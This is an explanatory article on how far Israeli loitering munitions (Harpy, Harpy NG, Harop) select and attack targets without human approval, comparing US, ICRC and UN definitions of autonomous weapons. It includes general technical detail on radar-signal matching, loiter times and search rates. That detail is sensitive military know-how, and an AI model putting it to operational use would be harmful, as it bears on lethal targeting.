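# Degrees of autonomy in Israeli loitering munitions: Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy

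## How a loitering munition attacks, and what "autonomous" means

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It flies to an area and circles there until its operator or its own sensors find a target, then dives into it and explodes. The press often calls such weapons suicide or kamikaze drones.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, sells three related loitering munitions. Harpy homes in on the signals of air-defence radars and has no operator after launch. Harop carries daylight and thermal cameras, and an operator picks its target from the video. Mini Harpy carries both a seeker for radar signals and cameras, and IAI offers it either with an operator who approves each attack or without one.

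IAI describes these weapons with phrases such as "fully autonomous" and "man in the loop", which a buyer, a diplomat and a missile engineer can each interpret differently. It is safer to break an attack into steps and ask whether a person or the machine performs each one.

### Between a missile and a drone

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), places loitering munitions between guided munitions and armed drones. A loitering munition dives into its target like a missile, but it can also stay in the air and manoeuvre like a drone.

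The crew of a guided missile normally finds and chooses a target, such as a particular tank or ship, before launch. Operators send a loitering munition to an area instead, and may know only that a target of some kind is probably there or may turn up later. The target is then found and selected during flight, and most of the argument about autonomy in these weapons concerns whether a person or the weapon does this.

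An armed drone also searches from the air, but it releases its missile and flies home, whereas a loitering munition is itself the missile. Because it is not meant to be recovered, an army can send it on missions too dangerous for a costlier aircraft, typically attacks on air defences. However, Boulanin and Verbruggen note that some larger models may be able to return to base if they find no target, though most loitering munitions destroy themselves.

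Loitering munitions range from models that fit in a soldier's backpack to ones that measure up to four metres and carry up to 32 kilograms. The American Switchblade can circle for 10 minutes and the Harpy NG, a later version of Harpy, for nine hours. Flight time affects control as well as range. Ten minutes after launch, the scene below is probably close to what the planners expected, but after several hours a military convoy may have left and refugees may be using the same road.

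Loitering munitions have a motor, a warhead, a guidance system, and a seeker, a camera or both. Many launch from a tube or canister with their wings folded, then open them in flight. Most also carry a datalink, a two-way radio connection that sends video and status reports to an operator and commands back to the weapon.

### Why Israel built one after 1982

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal where it is. An anti-radiation missile has a passive receiver that detects these transmissions and steers the missile toward their source. The crew can switch the radar off, which may save it, but the battery then cannot detect the attacker's aircraft, so they can pass. Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) therefore includes both destroying radars and missile sites and forcing the radars to stay off.

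During the 1982 Lebanon war, Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley with decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles. When the radar crews transmitted to track the decoys, they gave the missiles a signal to follow. Boulanin and Verbruggen call these operations highly successful and trace Harpy's development to them.

A loitering weapon is a small step from that method. An ordinary anti-radiation missile flies only briefly, so a radar crew can often outlast it by switching off the radar in time. A weapon that circles for hours is much harder to outlast, because the crew risks an attack whenever it switches the radar back on. Harpy combined a drone's endurance and a missile's radar-homing seeker in one airframe.

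It also helped that radars are unusually easy for a machine to recognise. A radar emits a signal whose frequency and pulse pattern a receiver can measure and compare with a stored list. Recognising a vehicle in a camera image is harder. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target-recognition software has existed since the 1970s, but its performance drops quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. So an early weapon could attack radars without an operator, but could hardly have done the same with trucks.

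Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States also started work on loitering weapons that could attack without an operator, including the German Taifun and the American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. None got beyond research and development, partly because of cost and technical problems, and partly because letting a machine do the targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. The cancellations left Israel to dominate the market for this type of weapon. A second generation appeared in the late 2000s, after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and consisted mostly of smaller weapons for use against insurgents. Most loitering munitions now have a remote operator.

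### The eight steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that is kept hidden in a wooded valley and driven onto the road to fire. It sends a loitering munition with a camera and a datalink. The attack has eight steps.

1. **Set the area and time.** Planners mark out a box ten kilometres by ten around the valley and allow two hours of circling.
2. **Define the target type.** They specify what to look for: a rocket launcher on a heavy truck.
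3. **Search.** The munition flies back and forth over the box while its camera sweeps the road.
4. **Detect and classify.** A warm, truck-sized shape appears. An operator at a screen, or software in the weapon, has to establish whether it is a launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy.
5. **Select one target.** There turn out to be two launchers on the road. One of them becomes the target.
6. **Decide to attack.** A person approves a strike on this launcher, now, given what is around it. Alternatively, a rule in the software starts the dive once the match is good enough.
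7. **Track and dive.** The guidance system keeps the weapon pointed at the launcher while it moves.
8. **Abort.** A tractor pulls out beside the launcher. The operator breaks off the attack, if the datalink works and enough seconds remain. Without an operator, only a rule in the weapon can do so, and only for conditions that its sensors can detect.

People carry out the first two steps even for the most independent loitering weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that humans determine the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance. A machine controls the last step, the dive, in almost any modern guided weapon, and few people object to that. The dispute is about the steps in between, from classification to the decision to attack.

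When a munition "decides" to attack with no person involved, its software tests whether sensor data meet a condition that somebody wrote earlier. It does not weigh the military value of a launcher against the danger to a farmer. In effect, a person decided in advance to attack any object that met the condition, without seeing the one that eventually did.

The system can also select a target while a person approves the attack. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), manufacturers present most current models as designating a target but leaving the operator to authorise the strike, monitor it over the datalink and call it off if conditions change. Bode and Watts warn that sensor-based targeting can make human control "more nominal than meaningful". This concern is reasonable, since an operator with a poor image and a few seconds may do little more than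 confirm the software's suggestion. Even a hurried approval matters, however, because the attack does not happen without it.

### Flying alone and choosing alone

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy in general terms as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. Autonomy is therefore specific to a task, so a weapon can be autonomous in one task but not in another.

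Following a route, circling and correcting for wind are flight tasks. An airliner's autopilot handles similar tasks, so automating them is not enough to make a weapon autonomous. Classifying objects, selecting one and starting the attack are targeting tasks. CSIS, a Washington research institute, writes in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that most uncrewed systems need a datalink to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. If jamming cuts that link, a drone without any autonomy can do none of these. A drone with autonomy only in flight may still reach the target area and circle there, but it cannot attack because its operator can no longer select a target. The attack can go ahead only if targeting is autonomous too.

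A sales brochure that promises "autonomous flight" or "autonomous navigation" therefore leaves open who chooses the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military policy commonly sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the three usual phrases to the categories of American policy. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

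| Phrase | What the person does after launch | If the person does nothing | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | No attack takes place | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Has no part in the attack | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous |

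IAI calls the first arrangement "man in the loop", sometimes shortened to MITL. Even careful authors blur the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop". Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the human-in-the-loop mode of loitering weapons as one in which an operator supervises the system and can abort until a few seconds before impact. Taken literally, that describes a person on the loop, because being able to supervise and abort an attack doesn't mean that anyone had to approve it.

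The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised systems, so a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can only interrupt it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage.

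The directive's entry on "specific target group" is the most important one for loitering munitions. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank, does not. In the valley, "those two launchers on the road" would be a specific group, but "any launcher of this model inside the box" would not. A planner who has set the area and defined the target type has therefore not yet selected a target in the directive's sense. This rebuts a common defence of such weapons, that a human chose the target by programming the target type.

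International bodies define autonomy in much the same way. A 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it triggers a strike itself when its sensor data match a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

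The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, a United Nations forum, drafted its own characterisation of such weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human operator set the target's parameters. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text's force is still disputed. In a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, Turkey called the characterisation descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and denied that the text's references to human control require constant direct control of a weapon.

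The American wording may change too. In memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

These definitions don't determine whether a weapon is lawful or permitted. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not mean a human in the loop, though readers often assume it does. A commander can exercise the required judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Before the 2023 revision, the CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*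 pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

Much of the confusion about Harpy and its relatives comes from an older meaning of "autonomous". In missile engineering, the word describes a weapon that guides itself to a pre-assigned target without further help from the launcher. For example, a crew picks a ship and fires, and the missile's own seeker guides it to that ship. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the word means that the weapon itself selects the target. An engineer and a diplomat may therefore both call a missile "fully autonomous" but disagree about whether a person chose its target.

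"Fire-and-forget" means that the user need not guide the weapon after launch. This term, too, does not specify who selected the target. The US directive classes fire-and-forget homing munitions as semi-autonomous only if the user relies on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets it can detect are ones an operator has selected. The directive calls the zone that the seeker covers at that moment its "acquisition basket".

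A loitering munition makes that condition harder to meet. A missile's seeker may switch on only for the last few seconds of flight, over a patch of sea where the crew has just located one ship. The munition in the valley searches a hundred square kilometres for two hours, and no procedure at launch can guarantee much about what will enter that area in that time. The directive does not specify a search time or area beyond which the weapon is attacking whatever matches rather than a target the operator selected, and some cases are hard to place. If an operator sends a radar-hunting munition against one known radar at a known site, with a search area drawn tightly around it, one can fairly argue that the operator has selected that radar and the weapon is merely waiting for it to transmit. That argument weakens as the area grows or as other radars with similar signals move into it, even though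 the weapon's hardware and software stay the same.

Some authors now use a much stricter standard than either of the two senses. CSIS defines autonomy at the level of the individual platform as the ability to take a goal from a user, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. It concludes that nobody has yet fielded a system that does all of this. Bode and Watts report that Harpy, a 1980s design, is widely regarded as an autonomous weapon system. These statements are compatible because CSIS considers how much of a mission a machine can handle, while the ICRC and US directive definitions depend only on whether a person selected the target, and even a fairly simple machine can select a target without a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that "autonomous weapons" has no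 settled meaning.

The narrower term "autonomous engagement" avoids most of the confusion over "autonomous". It means that the weapon selects and attacks a particular target without a person approving that attack. The term does not cover autonomous flight, and it applies however simple or sophisticated the software is.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. A munition that can switch between an autonomous mode and a human-controlled one can therefore meet the first definition even if a person approves every attack it makes. Boulanin and Verbruggen say Harop has two such modes, and IAI offers both for Mini Harpy, so a data sheet is not enough to determine who chose the target in a particular strike. Harpy is simpler because it has only the autonomous mode.

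## Harpy: attacking radars without an operator

IAI built Harpy for crews that do not know where their target is. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, company officials say that IAI already made fire-and-forget missiles, but that these left a gap when operators were unsure of a target's location. A truck-mounted air-defence battery can move overnight, and it reveals its new position only when its radar transmits. Harpy circles overhead until that happens. IAI advertises on its product page that customers can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

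IAI had finished developing Harpy by 1994, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. Much of the public information about how the weapon works comes from IAI's marketing. Watts and Bode warn that their entries are indicative only, since they have neither used these weapons nor seen them tested.

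### What people settle before launch

The fullest public account of a Harpy mission is *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which the aviation news site The Aviationist prepared with IAI's help. A crew first programs the weapon on the ground. Planners set a loitering area, which Harpy reaches by following GPS coordinates or a stored route, and choose which radars it may attack. Harpy carries an emitter library, a stored set of signal characteristics for known air-defence radars, and dives only after a signal matches an entry.

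In the basic version, nobody can correct these choices after launch. Planners therefore have to consider beforehand every radar that might transmit in the area over the next several hours, including their own army's. If both sides operate the same model, planners can only target the enemy's radars by adding that model to the library, which also endangers friendly crews.

The crew fires Harpy from a canister, usually on a truck and well away from the target. A rocket booster pushes the weapon out, its wings unfold, and a piston engine driving a rear propeller takes over. Harpy then flies itself. IAI officials told Vayu Aerospace that its navigation relies on internal and external systems. Palladyne AI's *Harpy Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's page, adds that the weapon can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable. Harpy needs no radio link to its crew, so jamming such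 a link does not stop the attack.

### From a radar signal to a dive

On reaching the area, Harpy switches on its passive anti-radiation seeker and begins to circle. When a radar comes on, the seeker measures the signal, and software compares the measurements with the emitter library.

IAI does not publish its library entries, so the entry in this example is invented. Suppose it lists a missile-guidance radar with a frequency between 5.4 and 5.9 gigahertz and a rate of 1,500 to 2,000 pulses per second. A signal at 5.6 gigahertz with 1,800 pulses per second matches because it falls inside both ranges. A ship's navigation radar at 9.4 gigahertz is outside the frequency range, so Harpy keeps circling.

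Some radars hop between frequencies or vary their pulses to make identification harder. An entry needs wide ranges to match these radars, but wider ranges also match more transmitters that merely resemble them. Engineers and intelligence staff have to choose the ranges in advance, and the software then applies them to every signal the seeker picks up.

Once a signal matches, Harpy dives and the seeker steers it toward the signal's source. The dive can be vertical. According to The Aviationist, IAI emphasises this because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly above them.

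| Engagement step | Who decides | How it works in the basic Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the area and time | People, before launch | Planners program the loitering area and choose when to launch; fuel limits the search |
| Define the target type | People, before launch | They load the emitter library |
| Search | The weapon | It circles with its seeker on |
| Detect and classify | The weapon | Software compares each signal with the library |
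| Select one target | The weapon | It takes a radar whose signal matches, following any stored priorities |
| Decide to attack | The weapon | The match starts the dive, and nobody approves it |
| Track and dive | The weapon | The seeker steers toward the transmitter |
| Abort | The weapon | It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting |

In the hunt for a rocket launcher in a wooded valley, classifying the truck, picking one of two launchers and approving the strike were separate steps, and a person could have intervened at each. Harpy nearly merges these steps. If only one radar is transmitting, a match with the library classifies it, selects it and starts the attack.

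One source, StrategyPage's military news article *Air Weapons* (2016), contradicts this account. It claims that an operator can also use onboard cameras to guide the original Harpy to a target that emits no signals. But Watts and Bode list a radio-frequency seeker as Harpy's only sensor, and IAI officials told Vayu Aerospace that the later Harop replaced this seeker with a camera and added a human operator to the attack. StrategyPage has probably confused Harpy with Harop, or with a camera-equipped version that IAI was developing.

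### What a match establishes

A match is good evidence that a particular type of radar is transmitting, and the seeker can follow the signal to its source. The identification is also militarily useful, because an air-defence radar helps shoot down aircraft and armies seldom switch one on in a war for harmless reasons.

The radar signal, however, leaves out much of what a commander would want to know. Suppose a Harpy is launched at six in the morning against radars in open farmland. At half past seven a mobile battery parks next to a clinic in a village, and at nine its crew switches on the radar. The signal has the same frequency and pulses as it would have had in the fields, so the Harpy matches it just as well and dives. It would also dive if the planners' own troops had captured the radar at eight and were testing it, or if the two governments had agreed a ceasefire in the meantime.

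Harpy's seeker detects types of radar that planners listed because the enemy was known to use them. It cannot detect whether a particular radar is hostile, although a report by FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, describes Harpy as attacking any hostile radar that comes on in its vicinity. The distinction matters little where only one army owns a listed type, but more where several countries have bought it. A decoy that copies the signal closely enough would also match.

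Even if Harpy hits the antenna precisely, it may still kill people standing nearby. How many it kills depends partly on the warhead, and published figures for the warhead's weight differ. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives 15 kilograms for the original version, StrategyPage gives 23 and FlightGlobal gives 32.

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones, and matching a radar signal helps with that. It also requires them to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The signal doesn't help with that judgement, which Harpy's planners have to make for the whole area and flight before the weapon has found anything. An IAI official quoted by Vayu Aerospace effectively concedes this by crediting the human operator in Harop with "greatly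 avoiding collateral damage".

### When the radar switches off

If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, Harpy loses the signal it steers by. It then breaks off the attack automatically and, according to Watts and Bode, re-enters its loiter pattern. When the radar comes back on, the weapon can attack again.

Radar crews have long protected themselves by transmitting only briefly. According to StrategyPage, they switch on for perhaps a few seconds and off again before an aircraft with an anti-radiation missile can get a fix on them. Against Harpy, this works only while they stay silent, because the weapon is still overhead. Harpy can therefore suppress a radar even when it aborts its attack. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which the trade press calls a near-copy of Harpy, reportedly works in a similar way. Officials at its manufacturer say that after losing a signal it can loiter for more than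 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on.

The Harpy automatically aborts its attack only if it loses the radar's signal. The radar's crew can therefore stop the attack by switching the radar off. If a bus stops next to the radar, the signal does not change and the dive continues. The basic Harpy also has no operator who could abort the attack.

### How old the last human decision can be

In the basic Harpy, the last human decision that affects the attack is the decision to launch, so the time between that decision and impact is the length of the flight.

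At the original Harpy's top speed, which StrategyPage gives as 185 km/h, flying to a loitering area 200 kilometres away, the range Watts and Bode list, would take about 65 minutes. Boulanin and Verbruggen put its loitering time at 120 minutes, so impact could come between about 65 minutes and three hours and five minutes after launch. StrategyPage gives a total flight time of six hours, which would allow nearly five hours of loitering at that distance.

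The Aviationist gives a much higher top speed of 225 knots (417 km/h), at which the journey would take only 29 minutes. But the slower figure fits better with Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which reports that Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). That works out at roughly 190 km/h.

Brookings compares these numbers with those of the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile carried by aircraft. The HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, and a range of about 55 miles (90 kilometres).

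| Weapon | Possible time between launch and impact |
|---|---|
| HARM | Up to about 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy, 200 km away, two hours of loitering | 65 minutes to 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Harpy, 200 km away, six hours of flight in all | 65 minutes to 6 hours |
| Harpy NG, 200 km away, nine hours of flight in all | 1 hour 40 minutes to 9 hours |

The last row uses an average speed of 120 km/h, which Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reports for Harpy NG, the version IAI unveiled in 2016. Nine hours is 120 times as long as the HARM's flight, and long enough for an air defense battery to move to another district.

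The information is also older than these times suggest, because planners draw the loitering area from reconnaissance collected before launch, perhaps the previous day. But a crew can shorten the gap by launching from closer in or late in the operation. The long flight time is a maximum, and the commander decides how much of it to risk.

### Adding a datalink

People can shorten the gap by sending the weapon newer information. FlightGlobal reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink and a sensor that combined the radar seeker with a camera. An army would launch a "squadron" of these weapons toward an area, where they would loiter and receive continuous updates on potential targets. A ground station or an aircraft would prioritize the attacks.

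This would move part of target selection from the weapon to a person, but how much depends on what the operator sends. If the operator assigns a Harpy to one particular radar, a person has selected the target. If the operator only ranks types of radar, such as long-range search radars ahead of short-range ones, the weapon still selects the individual radar to hit. FlightGlobal's reports describe the operator allocating targets and setting priorities, but not approving each dive, so a datalink alone would not make this Harpy a human-in-the-loop weapon.

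The United States and Israel argued over the same upgrade in 2004 and 2005. China had bought Harpys in 1994 and contracted with IAI in 2003 to upgrade them, according to American sources cited by FlightGlobal. Washington demanded that Israel drop the work, even though Harpy contained no American-made subsystems. Israeli officials maintained that they were only refurbishing old drones, while American officials believed the work added new technology.

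If the Israeli description was right, China would have got back the same weapon it had bought, which picks its own radar targets after launch. The improved version that FlightGlobal described would have let Chinese forces direct individual drones to selected targets. According to another FlightGlobal report, China was buying the datalink version outright for $100 million, which conflicts with the account of an upgrade to existing stock. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that, under the settlement, China would get no upgrade. Its older Harpys therefore presumably still choose their own targets.

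The upgrade that worried Washington would have given people more say over targets. Human control can make a weapon more dangerous to the enemy. An operator who can assign six Harpys to six radars wastes fewer of them than a commander whose Harpys might all dive at the first radar to come on. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argues more generally that armies have their own reasons to prefer weapons that stay connected to people, since these are less likely to hit friendly troops or civilians, or to miss and waste an expensive munition.

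### Harpy NG and its list of targets

IAI showed Harpy NG ("New Generation") at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016. According to AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016), it put the Harpy concept into the airframe of Harop, which flies higher, farther and longer. Ynetnews gives an endurance of about nine hours, 40 percent more than the previous model, though Defense Update gives a loitering time of about six hours.

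The new seeker can also receive the lower frequencies that modern air-defence radars increasingly use. Military Wiki's *IAI Harpy NG*, which is not a strong source, says that coverage grew from 2–18 gigahertz to 0.8–18 gigahertz. The wider band lets the weapon find more military radars, but it also lets it detect some civilian air-traffic radars that transmit between 1 and 2 gigahertz, so the weapon relies more on its library to exclude them.

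The most interesting change in Harpy NG is that operators can program several attack scenarios before launch, according to Ynetnews. If the weapon establishes that its primary target is not there, it goes on to a secondary target or crashes in an area the operators chose beforehand.

People still set the list, its order and the crash area. The weapon determines when to move down the list, and it has to treat a radar that isn't transmitting as absent, because its seeker only receives signals and can't distinguish a radar that has left from one whose crew has switched it off. Suppose planners rank a long-range search radar first and an older gun-control radar second. If the search radar's crew keeps it off for long enough, Harpy NG may attack the older radar and leave the more valuable one undamaged a few kilometres away. A commander with fresh reconnaissance pictures might have waited. The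 software can only apply the planners' rule, and IAI does not publish how long that rule makes the weapon wait.

The crash area addresses a different danger, that an armed drone will run out of fuel over a place nobody chose. But planners choose it up to nine hours before the weapon comes down and have to assume it will still be empty.

### Does Harpy NG have an operator mode?

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Harpy NG has both a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous one, and that the autonomous mode seems to be reserved for suppressing air defences. IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, describes the weapon as "fully autonomous and independent" and mentions no operator mode. A buyer can decide how much control to keep if Boulanin and Verbruggen are right, but can decide only whether to launch the weapon if the brochure is complete.

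Most of the other evidence supports the brochure. When IAI unveiled Harpy NG, both AIN and Defense Update called it autonomous and used "man in the loop" only for IAI's camera-guided weapons. The human-controlled mode that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe also suits Harop better, because it involves searching with optical and infrared sensors, and the launch reports describe only a radar seeker on Harpy NG. Boulanin and Verbruggen cover Harpy NG, Harop and a third Israeli munition, the Orbiter 1K, in a single sentence, so they may have attributed one of Harop's features to Harpy NG.

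Still, a one-page sales brochure is weak proof that Harpy NG has no human-controlled mode. IAI had worked on a datalink and a camera for the earlier Harpy, and Harpy NG shares its airframe with a weapon that has both, so a customer could plausibly order a version controlled by an operator. But there is little evidence that such a version exists, and the standard Harpy NG very probably attacks without an operator.

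### An autonomous weapon or a patient missile?

Anti-radiation missiles have homed in on radars for decades, and few people call them killer robots. Harpy uses the same kind of seeker against the same kind of target, but it spends hours searching. Whether it belongs in a different category depends on how much weight one gives to that difference.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) classify weapons by what the person launching them knows. In their example, a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The missile may have no data on that particular aircraft, but the pilot has already chosen the target, and times and aims the shot so that no other aircraft is in the seeker's view.

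A Harpy crew chooses a class of target and a broad area. It does not know which radar the weapon will hit, or whether it will hit any. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the human is out of the loop for selecting specific targets. In 2014, Scharre named Harpy as one of only two fully autonomous weapons in existence, the other being the PMK-2, a Russian mine that releases a torpedo. This view of Harpy is widely held, but Bode and Watts caution that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

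Boulanin and Verbruggen write that loitering weapons on autonomous missions against air defences operate "very much like an anti-radiation missile". Their data set nevertheless lists Harpy among the weapons that find and attack targets without help. A sceptic could go further and argue that Harpy is no more autonomous than a missile, because its software makes no decisions that a missile's seeker does not also make. On this view, the two differ only in endurance, and no particular flight time clearly separates a missile from an autonomous weapon.

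Harpy's longer flight time changes what people have to know before they fire it. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with an early homing torpedo, the German Wren of the Second World War. Its range was so short that a submarine captain who fired one into empty sea, hoping a ship would turn up, would have wasted it. Captains therefore had to find a ship first, which meant that a person chose the target. Harpy's endurance removes that constraint, and IAI advertises this as an advantage, saying that customers can launch without knowing where the target is.

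Defenders of the missile comparison can answer that crews do not launch Harpys at random. The US Navy once had a weapon that searched for ships over a wide area, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, and withdrew it in the 1990s. Navy officers told Scharre that nobody had really understood how to use it. Without knowing roughly where the Soviet ships were, they could not tell where to fire, and if they had known exactly, an ordinary homing missile would have been enough. An army that uses Harpy well must therefore have good reasons to expect enemy radars in the area. Much depends on this human judgement before launch, but expecting radars in an area does not amount to selecting the one that Harpy hits.

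Another objection is that Harpy is too simple to count as autonomous. It compares numbers with a list, much as a thermostat compares a temperature with a setting. Scharre reports that in 2014 the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, leaned toward reserving the word "autonomous" for machines with a higher degree of reasoning. He agrees that complexity matters, since complicated machines are harder to predict. But he doubts anyone could say how much reasoning is enough. People used to think playing chess required intelligence, and many changed their minds once a computer could do it.

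He also points out that a simple weapon can still be dangerous. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system, which most people would call merely automated, shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed their crews. This is the stronger reply in Harpy's case, because its simple software endangers the village clinic by checking so little.

Brookings compares Harpy to an airborne mine, which may be a better comparison than a missile or a robot. Soldiers place a mine and leave, and it goes off when something with the right characteristics comes along. Like a mine, Harpy waits for a trigger that people defined earlier, but it flies toward its target and responds to a far more specific trigger than a footstep. It also stops being a threat within hours, while a landmine can remain deadly for decades.

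In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups "Harpy-class" munitions with the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, all of which can engage targets without a person firing each shot. But a Phalanx crew is on the ship that the gun defends, and can watch what it is shooting at and turn it off. Harpy searches enemy territory up to 200 kilometres from its crew, who in the basic version can't see what it is attacking or call it off.

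Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the definitions of the US directive and the Red Cross. The missile comparison is more persuasive as an argument that some uses of it are acceptable. Bode and Watts want binding international rules that would limit how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate, keep them out of populated areas, and restrict them to targets that are military by nature. An air-defence radar is clearly military by nature. A one-hour search over a small patch of desert might also meet the other limits, but a nine-hour search over a city would not, even with the same seeker and library on board.

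## Harop: an operator picks the target on video

Harpy cannot attack a radar that stays switched off. IAI solved this in Harop by replacing the radar receiver with an electro-optical/infrared (EO/IR) seeker, which combines a daylight camera and a heat camera, and by adding a datalink to an operator.

Harop's camera made an operator necessary because software was still poor at recognising targets in camera images when IAI began work on the weapon, reportedly in the late 1990s. The camera also allowed attacks on targets that emit no signal. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), an October sales brochure, lists uncrewed boats, command posts, supply depots and tanks alongside air defences. A command post may be an ordinary house that differs from its neighbours only in having a few more vehicles outside, which no stored signature describes.

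Harop and the current Harpy share an airframe shape, launch canisters, a ground control shelter and nearly all their training and logistics, according to The Aviationist. Someone looking at a truck of sealed canisters could not tell whether the weapons inside choose their own targets or wait for an operator.

### From the holding area to the dive

IAI's older product page, which Watts and Bode quote, and the account in The Aviationist describe a Harop mission the same way. Before launch, the crew programs each weapon with a "holding area". Harop flies there by itself and circles. During this stage, the operator in the mission control shelter only checks each weapon's position and status from time to time.

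The operator then directs one Harop to the target area and watches its video while the others keep circling. When a suitable target appears, the operator selects it in the image and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target, dives and detonates its warhead on impact. The operator can send a second Harop to film the result.

Harpy starts searching for targets when it reaches its loitering area, whereas Harop waits in its holding area until an operator assigns it a target. IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015) describes flights for a foreign customer in which the weapon circled for several hours before target selection. In a Harpy mission, those hours would fall between the last human decision and the impact, but Harop's operator decides at the end of the wait. At 420 km/h, the top speed given in Autonomy Global's *IAI's Advanced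 HAROP Loitering Munition Gets Stealth Upgrade and Naval Integration*, a vertical dive from the weapon's 15,000-foot ceiling would take about 40 seconds. A shallow approach would take longer, but still minutes at most.

Searching by video is slow. IAI (2017) advertises "360 degrees hemispherical coverage", which means that the camera can point in any direction below the aircraft, but it shows only part of that area at a time. If the picture covers 500 by 400 metres of ground and an operator needs five seconds to check it, one complete search of the ten-by-ten-kilometre box around the valley with the hidden rocket launcher would take 500 pictures and about 42 minutes. A launcher that drives out, fires and hides again within ten minutes could easily escape. In *Loitering Munitions*, a Naval News text that IAI sponsored, the company compares searching with a camera alone to looking "through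 a straw", though it does so to promote Mini Harpy.

An army can avoid this problem by using another system to find the target. Germany tested Harop with the KZO, a Rheinmetall surveillance drone, and the partners had completed various tests by the end of 2011. The surveillance drone can search a wide area, so the Harop operator only has to find the reported vehicle again. Germany eventually decided not to buy the combination, according to Watts and Bode.

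| Engagement step | Who performs it | How it works in Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Set the area and time | People | The crew programs the holding area; the operator later directs one weapon to a target area |
| Define the target type | People | The operator works from orders and does not need a signal library |
| Search | Operator and weapon | Harop flies and carries the camera; the operator directs the search and watches the video |
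| Detect and classify | Operator, perhaps with software help | IAI does not publish whether software marks objects in the picture |
| Select one target | Operator | The operator picks it in the video image |
| Decide to attack | Operator | The operator gives the attack command |
| Track and dive | Weapon | Harop follows the selected target and steers into it |
| Abort | Operator | The operator breaks off the attack over the datalink |

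The human role in Harop is largest when choosing the target, a step Harpy carries out without an operator. A Harop operator who sees a bus pull up beside the radar can wait for it to leave or choose another target.

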